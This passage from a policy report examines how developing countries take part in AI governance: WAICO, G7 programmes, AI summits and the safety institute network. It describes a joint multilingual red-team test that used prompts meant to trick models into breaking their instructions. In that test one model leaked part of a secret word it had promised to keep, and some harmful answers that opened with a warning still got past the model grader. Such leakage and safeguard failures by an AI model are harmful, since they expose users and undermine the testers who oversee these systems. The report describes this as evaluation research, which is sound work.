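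Western critics doubt that China's programme offers much. Participants at the Brookings meeting called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that few senior officials had signed and few participants were African. Their doubt about commitments is reasonable, because the published accounts of the agreement by China's foreign ministry, SESEC and RCC mention no budget. It is harder to accept that few participants were African, since ten of the 29 founding members are. The critics may have meant senior African officials, as none of the five signatories whom China's foreign ministry named was from Africa.

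Other critics worry that WAICO will have too much influence. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, warns Western readers against dismissing the organisation as theatre and argues that it can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Both criticisms can be right, because an organisation with no budget for testing could still spread Chinese standards through training and product fairs.

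### Countries that accept both offers

At least 15 of the 36 members that SESEC lists besides China also take part in a G7 programme. Nine belong to Japan's Friends Group (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Senegal, Serbia and Viet Nam), and eight are partners of the G7's AI Hub (Algeria, the Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal, Tanzania and Zambia). Kenya and Senegal are in both.

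Kenya and Brazil were guests at the G7 summit in Évian a month before they became founding members of WAICO. Indonesia, which has applied to join the OECD, sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign the WAICO agreement.

Judging by what they have signed, which is the clearest evidence of their views, these three governments don't see the two offers as mutually exclusive. Joining both makes sense for a government that wants cloud credits from Italy, a course in Tokyo and an open model from China, since membership costs little. It can also use each side's offer to ask the other for more. But a small ministry has to send the same few officials to all the meetings.

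Kazakhstan has explained its position more openly. According to Xinhua, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. Three weeks earlier, Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure.

Pax Silica has 24 signatories. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department invited applications in July for three projects under it, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first pilot, with Panama's ports and customs authorities, is for tracking chip and mineral shipments. None of these projects would help a health ministry evaluate a chatbot. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which suggests that the June order worried US partners as well as critics.

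The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a G20 ministers' statement of 2 September as the start of an American answer to WAICO. The ministers agreed on innovation-friendly policy, training for workers, and investment in the industries that supply AI. China also agreed to the statement, so it is a poor example of rivalry between the two countries.

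China has asked the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cited the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in November. Neither is likely to accept soon. European membership would still be useful to Kenya or Indonesia, because European governments would probably ask for the budget and the voting rules to be public.

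### The September talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI. Axios reported that they had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The Business Times interprets the announcement as a practical attempt to build guardrails around their technology race. The two governments have not publicly promised to share warnings with other countries.

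Third countries have most to gain if the talks cover open-weight models. Developers cannot withdraw copies that users have already downloaded, so if Chinese and American experts found a dangerous fault in one of these models, every hospital that had downloaded it would need a warning so that it could replace its copy. At the Brookings meeting in July, participants said the two powers would have to cooperate on specific subjects, including joint responses to incidents with open-weight models, before the UN could achieve much. A Kenyan hospital would benefit if warnings from the incident channel reached the UN or national cyber emergency teams.

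The talks could also leave importing countries worse off. China has reportedly considered limiting exports of its best models, and the United States has been negotiating limits on the use of Chinese ones. If the two governments agreed that the most capable models were too dangerous to release openly, ministries that rely on open models as a backup would lose access to future versions without having a say, though the governments might well be right about the danger of some models.

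## AI summits and safety institutes

Countries that import AI have had a larger part in the AI summits than in the G7's work. The summits are a series of government meetings that began in Britain in November 2023. They led to a network of AI safety institutes, which has run some of the most detailed government tests of models in languages other than English.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

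*From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) traces how the summits' focus moved from the extreme risks of frontier models towards the use of AI for development. Over the same period, India went from being a signatory to hosting a summit.

| Summit | Main subject | Results | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Extreme risks of frontier models | The first safety institutes; a scientific report on AI risks | 13 of the 28 countries that signed |
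| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety institutes and company promises | An agreement to link the institutes; voluntary company commitments | None signed the leaders' declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, sustainability, access to infrastructure | A statement with about 60 signatories | India co-hosted |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and everyday use | A declaration with 91 endorsers; two company commitments | India hosted |

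The network of AI safety institutes began in Seoul, where the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. Kenya and India signed only a broader statement that ministers issued the next day. In Paris, Brazil, China and India signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

Safety received less attention as developing countries gained influence, but they were not solely responsible. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States, for its own reasons, was a powerful ally of governments that mainly wanted data centres and training.

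### What New Delhi agreed

The New Delhi summit took place on 18 and 19 February 2026. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Brazil, Ethiopia and Bhutan, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.

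The declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras". One of them, secure and trusted AI, is about safety. Three are at least partly about capacity: democratising AI resources, developing people's skills, and giving people access to AI for social empowerment. The other three are economic growth, science, and efficient and resilient AI systems. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed this declaration a year after declining to sign the one in Paris, which suggests they thought it would constrain them little.

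Companies made more specific promises. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments along with four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One commitment is to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other is to work together on evaluating AI in different languages and cultures. This includes building tools and benchmarks for languages that developers have neglected, according to The Sunday Guardian.

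The promise on languages fills a gap in the G7's Code of Conduct, and Meta has at least a moral obligation to keep it, although the company has not filed a report with the OECD. But Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company can choose its languages, so a health ministry in East Africa can't insist on Swahili. When the ministry negotiates a contract with Google or OpenAI, though, it can cite the promise and ask what the company has done about Swahili since February.

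Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva meeting to focus on international law. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers don't control global AI governance, BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports. According to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), Swiss officials said they chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality. The UN's Global Dialogue has a similar purpose, so a small foreign ministry with only one AI specialist may have to decide which of the two meetings to prioritize.

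### The network of institutes

The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only developing economy. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the launch (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). He hoped the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules that could hold back innovation (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*).

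At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

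The new emphasis could help countries that import AI or leave them worse off. A ministry can use a good measurement method for its own purposes, such as checking a chatbot's medical advice. However, the US standards agency NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the network's recent work mainly as measuring what AI systems can do. If members spend most of their time on that, they will have less time to test whether safeguards work in languages such as Swahili.

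So far the network's members have mostly shared methods. Early in 2026 they published a list of practices for automated tests and the questions they had not agreed on. They completed their first full guidance at a July meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and keep records. The network wrote it for outside evaluators, so a ministry without its own testers could hire a firm and require it to follow the guidance.

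Individual members also published papers on specific problems. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to identify the decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then run a light test before a deep one. This is good advice for a ministry with a few weeks to decide on a chatbot. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product as well as the model inside it, which would catch faults like those in the software around the Kenyan pregnancy chatbot. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that could help attackers.

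Network membership is not known to bring early access to models. Anthropic's list of the outside testers who examined Fable before its launch included Britain's institute but not Kenya's. Membership does give Kenya a place in some discussions. The G7's planned talks on AI risk assessments will include network members, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

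### One joint test, step by step

Singapore's institute led a joint test in ten languages, which Vij and colleagues describe in full. The institutes wanted a common method for checking safeguards in many languages and wanted to know whether a language model could do the grading.

The evaluation began with 699 prompts from three public collections. 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions, for instance by revealing a password. Another 148 concerned private information, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations had 100 each. Some prompts were harmless and tested how the model treats ordinary requests.

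The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. They translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore then gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, and recorded the answers.

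A third model graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes graded the same answers, and their grades overrode the model's when the two disagreed. Kenya's team graded the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but always stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Safeguards against trick prompts were the weakest, and those on intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. Both models, however, protected privacy less well in English than in the best of the other languages.

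In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of prompt, about twice the largest overall gap between English and any other language. A ministry buying a Swahili service may therefore gain more from choosing the right model than from any general effort to make AI safer in African languages.

The Kenyan graders found problems that a percentage doesn't show. The models sometimes answered Swahili questions in English, mixed the two languages, or repeated the question instead of answering it. In one answer, a model promised not to reveal a secret word and then gave part of it away. When asked what to do after someone hacks your online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions, which was harmless but of little use to someone who had just been hacked.

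India is not a member of the network, so Canada's institute handled Telugu, a major language of southern India. One native speaker did all the grading. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The Canadian team thought the safest reply to most of these prompts would have been to admit that it didn't understand the language, which the model rarely did. The team also noted that some answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question.

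The test results are a good reason not to rely on a model as the only grader. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the grading model caught only 41 of them. In the other model's corresponding set, it caught 11 of the 30 that people judged unacceptable. The answers it missed most often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details anyway. In Swahili, the grader's judgments differed from people's on at most 5% of answers, but it recorded a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal.

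Local law matters as much as language in safety testing. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test for piracy no longer did. Kenyan graders would face the same problem if they used prompts written abroad about medicines or land.

Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative. They ran most tests only once, on two models that are now old, and had few graders per language. According to the Japanese team, the graders could also see which model had written an answer and the grading model's assessment of it, which may have influenced them. None of the prompts tested medical advice, so the results don't show whether a pregnancy chatbot is safe.

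The method would work for medical advice, though, if clinicians replaced the crime prompts with patients' questions. Grading 699 answers from each of two models, at two minutes per answer, would take one person about six working days, but a careful test would need at least two people and several runs. The institutes have published the prompts with Singapore's free testing software, Moonshot, so a university in Dar es Salaam could repeat the Swahili part on current models.

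The network applied several of the lessons in its next joint test, which covered AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the institutes used two grading models instead of one and asked people to record more about the quality of each answer.

### Institutes in Kenya, India and Brazil

The reports on the joint tests refer to "Kenya AISI", but it's not clear that Kenya has an institute like Britain's. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office in Africa. "Kenya AISI" may be a name for the people who represent Kenya in the network. Kenya is not known to have published a budget or staff number for them.

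Kenya does have a training centre, which Thigo opened in December 2025 at the Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology. The university describes it as Kenya's national AI hub, and it is a founding member of the UN's network of AI capacity-building centres. The centre could teach the joint test's grading method, using the prompts the Kenyan team has already checked.

India's AI Safety Institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body connects the universities, start-ups, companies and government offices that do much of the work, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about ₹103 billion (over $1 billion). The approved plan allocates about ₹205 million (a little over $2 million), or 0.2% of the total, to "safe and trusted AI".

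Britain started its AI safety institute in 2023 with £100 million, more than 50 times the figure for India's, and the institute had over 100 technical staff by 2025. India's institute may receive money from other sources, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

The Indian mission has also spent more slowly than planned. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the year to March 2026, cut this to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for the following year, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). More than 85% of the ₹11 billion the mission has paid out in computing subsidies went to building Indian generative models. That sum is over 40 times the five-year allocation for safety, although India will need to test its own models as well as imported ones.

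Brazil has no known AI safety institute and does not belong to the international network of such institutes. The AI bill that its Senate passed in December 2024 would have the national data protection authority coordinate the country's AI regulators. A regulator like this could demand documents from a supplier, which a research institute usually can't do, but it would need engineers to assess them.

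### The proposal for an African institute

Segun, Adams and their 23 co-authors work mostly at African universities and research centres. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, also contributed to the joint test, which suggests how few specialists there are. In their paper, AI safety concerns the "significant threats AI systems pose to the security of both humanity and the environment". This is much wider than the network's focus on measurement, so they discuss risks that chatbot tests rarely cover.

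One concern is job loss. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by its outsourcing industry's count, and chatbots could replace many of those who answer customers' questions for foreign companies. Another is electronic waste, such as worn-out chips, which ends up at dumps like Agbogbloshie in Accra. The paper also covers familiar misuse, such as fraud in Ghana, where criminals have used deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for money by mobile phone.

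The paper's evidence of neglect comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which recorded whether countries had government rules, government action or work by other groups on AI safety and reliability. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index had any of these, and only Kenya had all three. Researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy, so the situation may have improved since.

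Segun and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Governments should base AI rules on human rights, with particular attention to the people most likely to suffer from AI's economic effects.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute.
- Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI, including how to recognise false content.
- Researchers should build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
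- The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety for at least ten years, publish an annual report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

The proposed institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and suggest policies. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models and represent African priorities abroad. The paper doesn't specify a host country, budget or staff size, and no government or donor is known to have taken up the plan.

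Testing locally developed models first is questionable. Most Africans who use AI use foreign models, and an African start-up's health chatbot usually depends on one. An institute that began with the foreign models already in use in clinics would protect more people sooner. When it tested a local product, it could report faults in the foreign model separately from faults in the software built on top of it.

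The language benchmarks may be the most useful proposal. Swahili was the only African language among the ten in the joint test, and a benchmark in Hausa or Amharic would help developers and governments that use those languages. The early warning system is riskier. The paper describes African governments that have used technology to watch their critics, and a system that detects "disinformation" in private messages could help them do more of it. Journalists' groups or universities would run it more safely than interior ministries.

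### A continental institute, national ones or access to existing ones

The main argument for a single African institute is that money and specialists are scarce. If a team of ten costs $500,000 a year, separate teams for the African Union's 55 members would cost $27.5 million a year and require 550 specialists. A single institute with 50 staff would cost $2.5 million. Many languages are spoken in more than one country, so one Swahili test would serve several countries. A developer is also more likely to give one institute representing the continent access to a new model than to give it to 55 small offices.

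National institutes have the advantage of being close to decision-makers. Tanzania's health ministry can stop a hospital from using a dangerous chatbot, but an institute in another country can only advise against it. National staff also know the local law and can visit a clinic when nurses report a fault. A continental body would have to satisfy 55 governments and would probably rely on foreign donors, and choosing a host city might take years.

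Access to existing institutes is the fastest and cheapest option, and Kenya has shown that it can work. Its team supplied knowledge of Swahili and in return helped develop the method and gained experience with it. But the institutes largely decide what to test, and they chose crime and privacy over medical advice. Governments can also change the institutes' priorities, as the network's new name shows. A country that depended on American or British testers would be exposed to the kind of decision that cut off Fable in June.

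Small national teams that share a centre look like the best arrangement. Each team would need only a few people, perhaps in a university, who speak the local languages and work with the health ministry. The centre would run the tests, keep the question sets and negotiate with developers. India uses a similar structure within one country, and Kenya's team could start the work for Swahili speakers without waiting for the African Union. If developers refused to deal with the centre, there would be much less reason to have one, and working through the existing institutes would become more attractive.

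### Developing countries and the International AI Safety Report

Experts from developing countries have a formal role in the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. For the first full edition in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Panel members comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writing team decide the content. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

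A nominee from Rwanda therefore sees the same drafts as one from the United States, but neither can veto a finding. The lack of a veto protects the report from political pressure, including from governments that would like to play down a risk. It also means that a nominee who thinks the report neglects African conditions must persuade the writers with evidence, and less research has been published on AI in Africa than on AI in Europe or the United States. The UN's Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has members from more regions but relies on much of the same research.

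Segun and colleagues organise their own list of risks by the report's three types: malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society. They call the report the gold standard in the field but find that African perspectives have little influence on the debate about AI safety. Research is the most direct way to change that. If Kenya's team published a yearly test of how the newest models handle Swahili, including their medical advice, the panel's Kenyan member could bring the results to the report's writers.

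## Obstacles to participation, compared across the cases

Kenya has a nominee on the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, has a team that grades Swahili answers, and has a place in most of the bodies that discuss AI. Few other developing countries participate as much. The seven cases differ in how much influence they offer developing countries and in what those countries gain by joining.

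| Case | Who sets the agenda | How a country joins | What it receives | Money committed | Tasks served | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group | The G7 wrote the texts; Japan convenes | It declares support | Meetings, courses, contacts | No common budget | Writing rules | 66 members, 34 at the 2026 meeting |
| Reporting Framework | The OECD, at the G7's request | Anyone can read reports; only companies from eligible countries can file | Company safety reports | None for importing countries | Reading documentation | 31 reports dated 2 October 2026 |
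| AI Hub | Italy and UNDP | It becomes a partner country (Africa only so far) | Cloud credits, mentoring, business contacts | About $3 million | Buying and deploying; security tests for start-ups | 120 start-up places filled |
| "Trusted partners" plan | The US government | No public criteria | Access to frontier models, if chosen | None | Testing, if chosen | No developing economy known to have qualified |
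| UN track | Member states, usually by consensus | Automatic for UN members | A seat, scientific reports, a network of training centres | No known pledges to the $3 billion fund | International rule-making | 163 delegations in Geneva; no workstreams |
| China's programme | China; WAICO's Council | It signs the WAICO agreement | Training places, open-weight models | No known total | Buying and deploying; rule-making | 38 signatories; 5,000 places offered |
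| Summits and safety institutes | The host government; the network's ten members | It endorses a declaration; few belong to the network | Declarations, shared test methods | No common budget known | Testing; rule-making | 91 endorsers; a joint test that included Swahili |

The money column lists only one amount, the AI Hub's, and it probably covers computing credits. Incident handling has the least support of the six tasks, and Cyber4Africa and the Paris call's early warnings cover only part of it.

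### Outside the room when others wrote the rules

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in none of them. Seven states, almost certainly the G7 members, had taken part in all seven. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) repeats the count and adds that most of the absent states are in the Global South.

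In September 2026, Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* was still quoting a 2024 count of the countries outside every AI initiative, which it credited to the UN's trade and development body. That count must be out of date. The New Delhi Declaration has 91 endorsers, a total that includes both countries and organisations, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). Even if ten of them are organisations, 81 countries have endorsed it, six more than the 75 that had joined any initiative in 2024. WAICO has since brought in countries such as Sudan and Mozambique. The number outside every initiative is probably now below 100, though nobody seems to have checked country by country. A recount could start from the database behind the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which tracks AI policy instruments around the world.

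A drop in the number of countries outside international AI agreements would not show that exclusion has ended, because a country can join after others have finished the text. The clearest case is the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which 58 of the Friends Group's 66 members had no part in writing. Many countries with an interest in AI also don't sign every agreement. The World Internet Conference cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety.

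The UN is the one forum open to every country, but countries that build frontier models can ignore it. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), a review by the organisation that runs Germany's internet domain, described the United States as rejecting the UN's panel and dialogue and relying on its own action plan and Pax Silica. The United States did send an adviser to Geneva in July. A small country can therefore have a full seat at the UN and still have no part in US decisions about who may use a model.

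### Too few people who can test a model

Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, mostly to a few countries whose companies offer higher pay and better equipment. They also list cities where AI talent is growing, including Lagos, Bangalore, Jakarta and São Paulo. Much of that talent probably works for companies, so a health ministry can have no AI engineers even in a city with many of them.

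Testing skills are scarce even in rich countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Nearly half had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for safety research. Fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a fifth had them for controlling the deployment of risky systems. The report attributes the uneven progress in research and red-teaming to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment.

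The gap was wider among the poorest countries in the sample, but there were only three of these (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), too few to represent the rest. Kenya was not among the 24.

The shortage also shows in the safety institutes' joint test, where the Telugu results depended on a single grader, although tens of millions of people speak the language.

A country needs only a few testers, but they have to stay in the country. An equal share of China's 5,000 training places might leave each developing economy with three people able to test a chatbot. If 42% of them left, fewer than two would remain. The 42% estimate is for elite researchers, and a nurse trained to grade medical answers is much less likely to get a job offer from California. This is a good reason to train clinicians and civil servants as testers, alongside engineers.

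### What Kenya's memberships cost in staff time

Kenya's 2026 calendar gives an idea of how much staff time it takes to belong to many forums. The table assumes that Kenya sent two officials to each meeting, and that each official spent two days travelling and three days preparing and reporting, besides attending the meeting.

| Meeting in 2026 | Kenya's part | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit, New Delhi, 16–20 February | Attendance on two of the five days assumed | 14 |
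| Hiroshima Friends Group, Tokyo, 15–16 March | Member; attendance assumed | 14 |
| G7 digital ministers, Paris, 29 May | Invited, and attended | 12 |
| G7 summit, Évian, 15–17 June | Partner country | 16 |
| UN network launch and Global Dialogue, Geneva, 5–7 July | Founding member of the network; attendance assumed | 16 |
| Safety institutes, Seoul, July | Member; attendance and a two-day meeting assumed | 14 |
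| WAICO signing, Shanghai, 16 July | Founding member | 12 |
| UN network members, Quang Ninh, 28 October | Member; attendance assumed | 12 |
| WAICO's first summit, Beijing | Member; attendance and a two-day meeting assumed | 14 |
| Total | | 124 |

Kenya also belongs to at least six bodies that require work between meetings: the Friends Group, the AI Hub, the UN network, WAICO, the network of safety institutes and the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. If each takes two days a month for calls, drafts and internal clearance, they add 144 person-days a year, bringing the total to 268, or about 1.2 full-time jobs. This total leaves out the African Union, UNESCO and the Commonwealth. Okolo and Raji report that the Commonwealth has its own AI consortium with four working groups.

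A country of Kenya's size can afford 1.2 jobs, but the meetings come close together and need the same few people. Five of the nine meetings fell between 29 May and the end of July. They account for 70 person-days, or about three-quarters of two officials' working time in that period. Fable was offline for part of the same period, so these officials may also have had to work out what the suspension meant for Kenya.

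One person takes about six days to grade a set of answers as large as the English one in the institutes' joint test, so the same 268 days would be enough to grade more than 40 such sets. Diplomats and graders are not interchangeable, but in a small ministry the same people may well do both jobs.

Travel is a further cost. Eighteen trips at an assumed $4,000 each would come to $72,000, more than the $50,000 assumed earlier as a tester's yearly cost. Hosts or donors sometimes pay. In the Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant writing about Nepal says that a project for wider participation in AI governance made the trip to the Geneva Dialogue possible. Such funding helps, but it lets the sponsor choose who goes, and the invitation may not be repeated.

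It makes sense for a ministry with one AI specialist to skip most of these meetings. Attendance at the Friends Group has fallen, which suggests that many governments already do.

### Computing power and local data

Rich countries have 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Africa has less than 1%, according to a World Internet Conference report. Citing the G7's AI Hub, the report adds that graphics chips used for AI often cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones, relative to income per person. Its figure for American private investment in AI in 2024, about $10.9 billion, is probably ten times too low, because UNDP's figure for 2023 was $67.2 billion. The report's other numbers therefore deserve some caution, but an error of that size would not close the gap in computing.

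Many people also lack an internet connection. Okolo and Raji report that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. They point out that poor connections make it harder to collect local data, so developers train models on material that leaves out local languages and habits.

Testing a hosted chatbot takes little computing power, but it requires real questions from local users and people who know the right answers, which the AI Hub's cloud credits don't provide. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University lists weak support for local languages, poor infrastructure and high costs among the constraints on developing countries.

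Kenya's PROMPTS service already receives about 15,000 questions a day, slightly more than Sharma and colleagues gathered for their whole study in Nepal. Before a ministry could use one day's messages as a test set, someone would have to get permission, remove names and have clinicians judge the answers. The judging alone would take one clinician about three months at two minutes per answer, but a few hundred well-chosen questions would be enough to start.

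The obstacles also differ considerably between developing countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) classifies Pacific island and Caribbean states as a separate type. According to Okolo and Raji, Pacific governments are concentrating on basic digital services. Fiji plans a national AI framework by 2027, and Papua New Guinea is preparing one. For these countries, a slow or missing internet connection may matter more than chatbot quality, and advice written for India or Kenya won't help them much.

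### Projects that end too soon

In a November 2025 report, the World Internet Conference concludes that most capacity-building projects consist of "phased assistance", without continuous institutional support or ways of passing on knowledge. The report gives no figures or source for this, but the programmes of 2026 offer a partial check.

Most of the cases involve short-term commitments. The AI Hub's Compute Accelerator ran for six months, the Friends Group's action plan covers a year, and the UN General Assembly has approved only one more session of the Dialogue. JICA's plan to work through existing universities is a partial exception.

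Short-term funding harms testing more than most other kinds of aid. A data centre keeps working after the donor leaves, but a test result holds only for the version tested, and suppliers change their models often. A six-month project might cover one or two versions of a chatbot that a clinic uses for ten years. Two testers at $50,000 a year each would cost $1 million over ten years, a small sum for a donor but an awkward one to commit if it approves funding one year at a time.

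Donors would have more reason to keep paying if someone measured how long their help lasted. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report is one of the few attempts to score countries on the help they give others, but only one of its 130 questions covers that help. It is a yes-or-no question about whether the government, or a body it funds, hosts, runs or pays for AI capacity building abroad that includes governance, safety or ethics. A one-week seminar for ten officials therefore counts the same as a ten-year programme.

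A "yes" matters for one of the report's 22 indicators, capacity building, because a country needs it to reach the top two of five tiers. The report's percentages imply that about nine of the 24 countries did so, which means at least that many provide some capacity-building help. Only the top tier also requires a country to keep its courses, materials or tools up to date. Elsewhere, the report suggests judging capacity building by whether people use and maintain the tools, which would be a much better test than the one it applied.

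Zeng Yi, who works at a Beijing institute for AI safety, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led both reports. Everyone in the two writing groups works for a Chinese institution or the World Internet Conference, and contributors include Tencent and Alibaba as well as foreign groups such as SaferAI. The second report is therefore not independent support for the first. China is also one of the 24 countries assessed, and it runs large training programmes for foreign officials, so it has an interest in a generous scoring rule. The writers reduce this problem by not publishing overall scores or rankings, but that also keeps outsiders from seeing which countries answered "yes" with very little to support it.

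### Growth before safety at home

Some governments could pay for more safety work but choose not to. India is the clearest case, since its national AI mission set aside only 0.2% of its budget for safe and trusted AI. Raising that share to 1% would provide more than $10 million and take little money from chips and models, which get most of the budget.

Many people in developing countries defend the emphasis on growth. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the New Delhi summit with centering its discussions on the Global South's priorities, especially wider access to AI resources. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) also welcomes a summit that treated AI as a route to development and not only a risk, but it asks what the 88 signatures then on the declaration mean for governance led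 by the Global South.

The priority is reasonable where few people use AI yet, but a ministry that buys chatbots still has to check them.

Rich countries set a poor example on AI incident reporting. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, only six of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for it. The sample includes 13 high-income countries, so at least seven of those lack such arrangements. An Indian finance official could fairly ask why India should spend more on incident reporting when most of the high-income countries assessed have no stable system for it.

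### Does a seat change the text?

None of the seven cases includes a clear example of a developing country joining an existing group and then changing that group's text. People who urge developing countries to join more bodies assume that members have this influence.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI comes closest, although it isn't one of the seven cases. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating it, according to Okolo and Raji, who don't credit them with any particular clause. None of the five had signed it by July 2025. Their delegates may well have changed some wording, but their influence is hard to trace because early drafts and the reasons for changing them seldom become public.

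Developing countries have had far more visible influence when they wrote the first draft. India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration devoted three of its seven themes to resources, skills and access. China drafted the UN resolution of July 2024. Chile hosted the meeting that produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in 2023. In 2025 Rwanda hosted the summit that produced the Africa Declaration, which proposes a $60 billion AI fund and has the support of 49 of the African Union's 55 members. New Delhi is weaker evidence of this influence because the American retreat from safety made India's task easier. All four efforts needed a host or sponsor with staff and money, which excludes most of the 118 countries.

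Kenya has found another way to participate. Its team wrote the analysis of the Swahili results in the institutes' joint test, so other testers now read Kenya's account of what goes wrong in Swahili. The technical report is not binding, but future rules on multilingual testing may well draw on it.

### Proposals for reform

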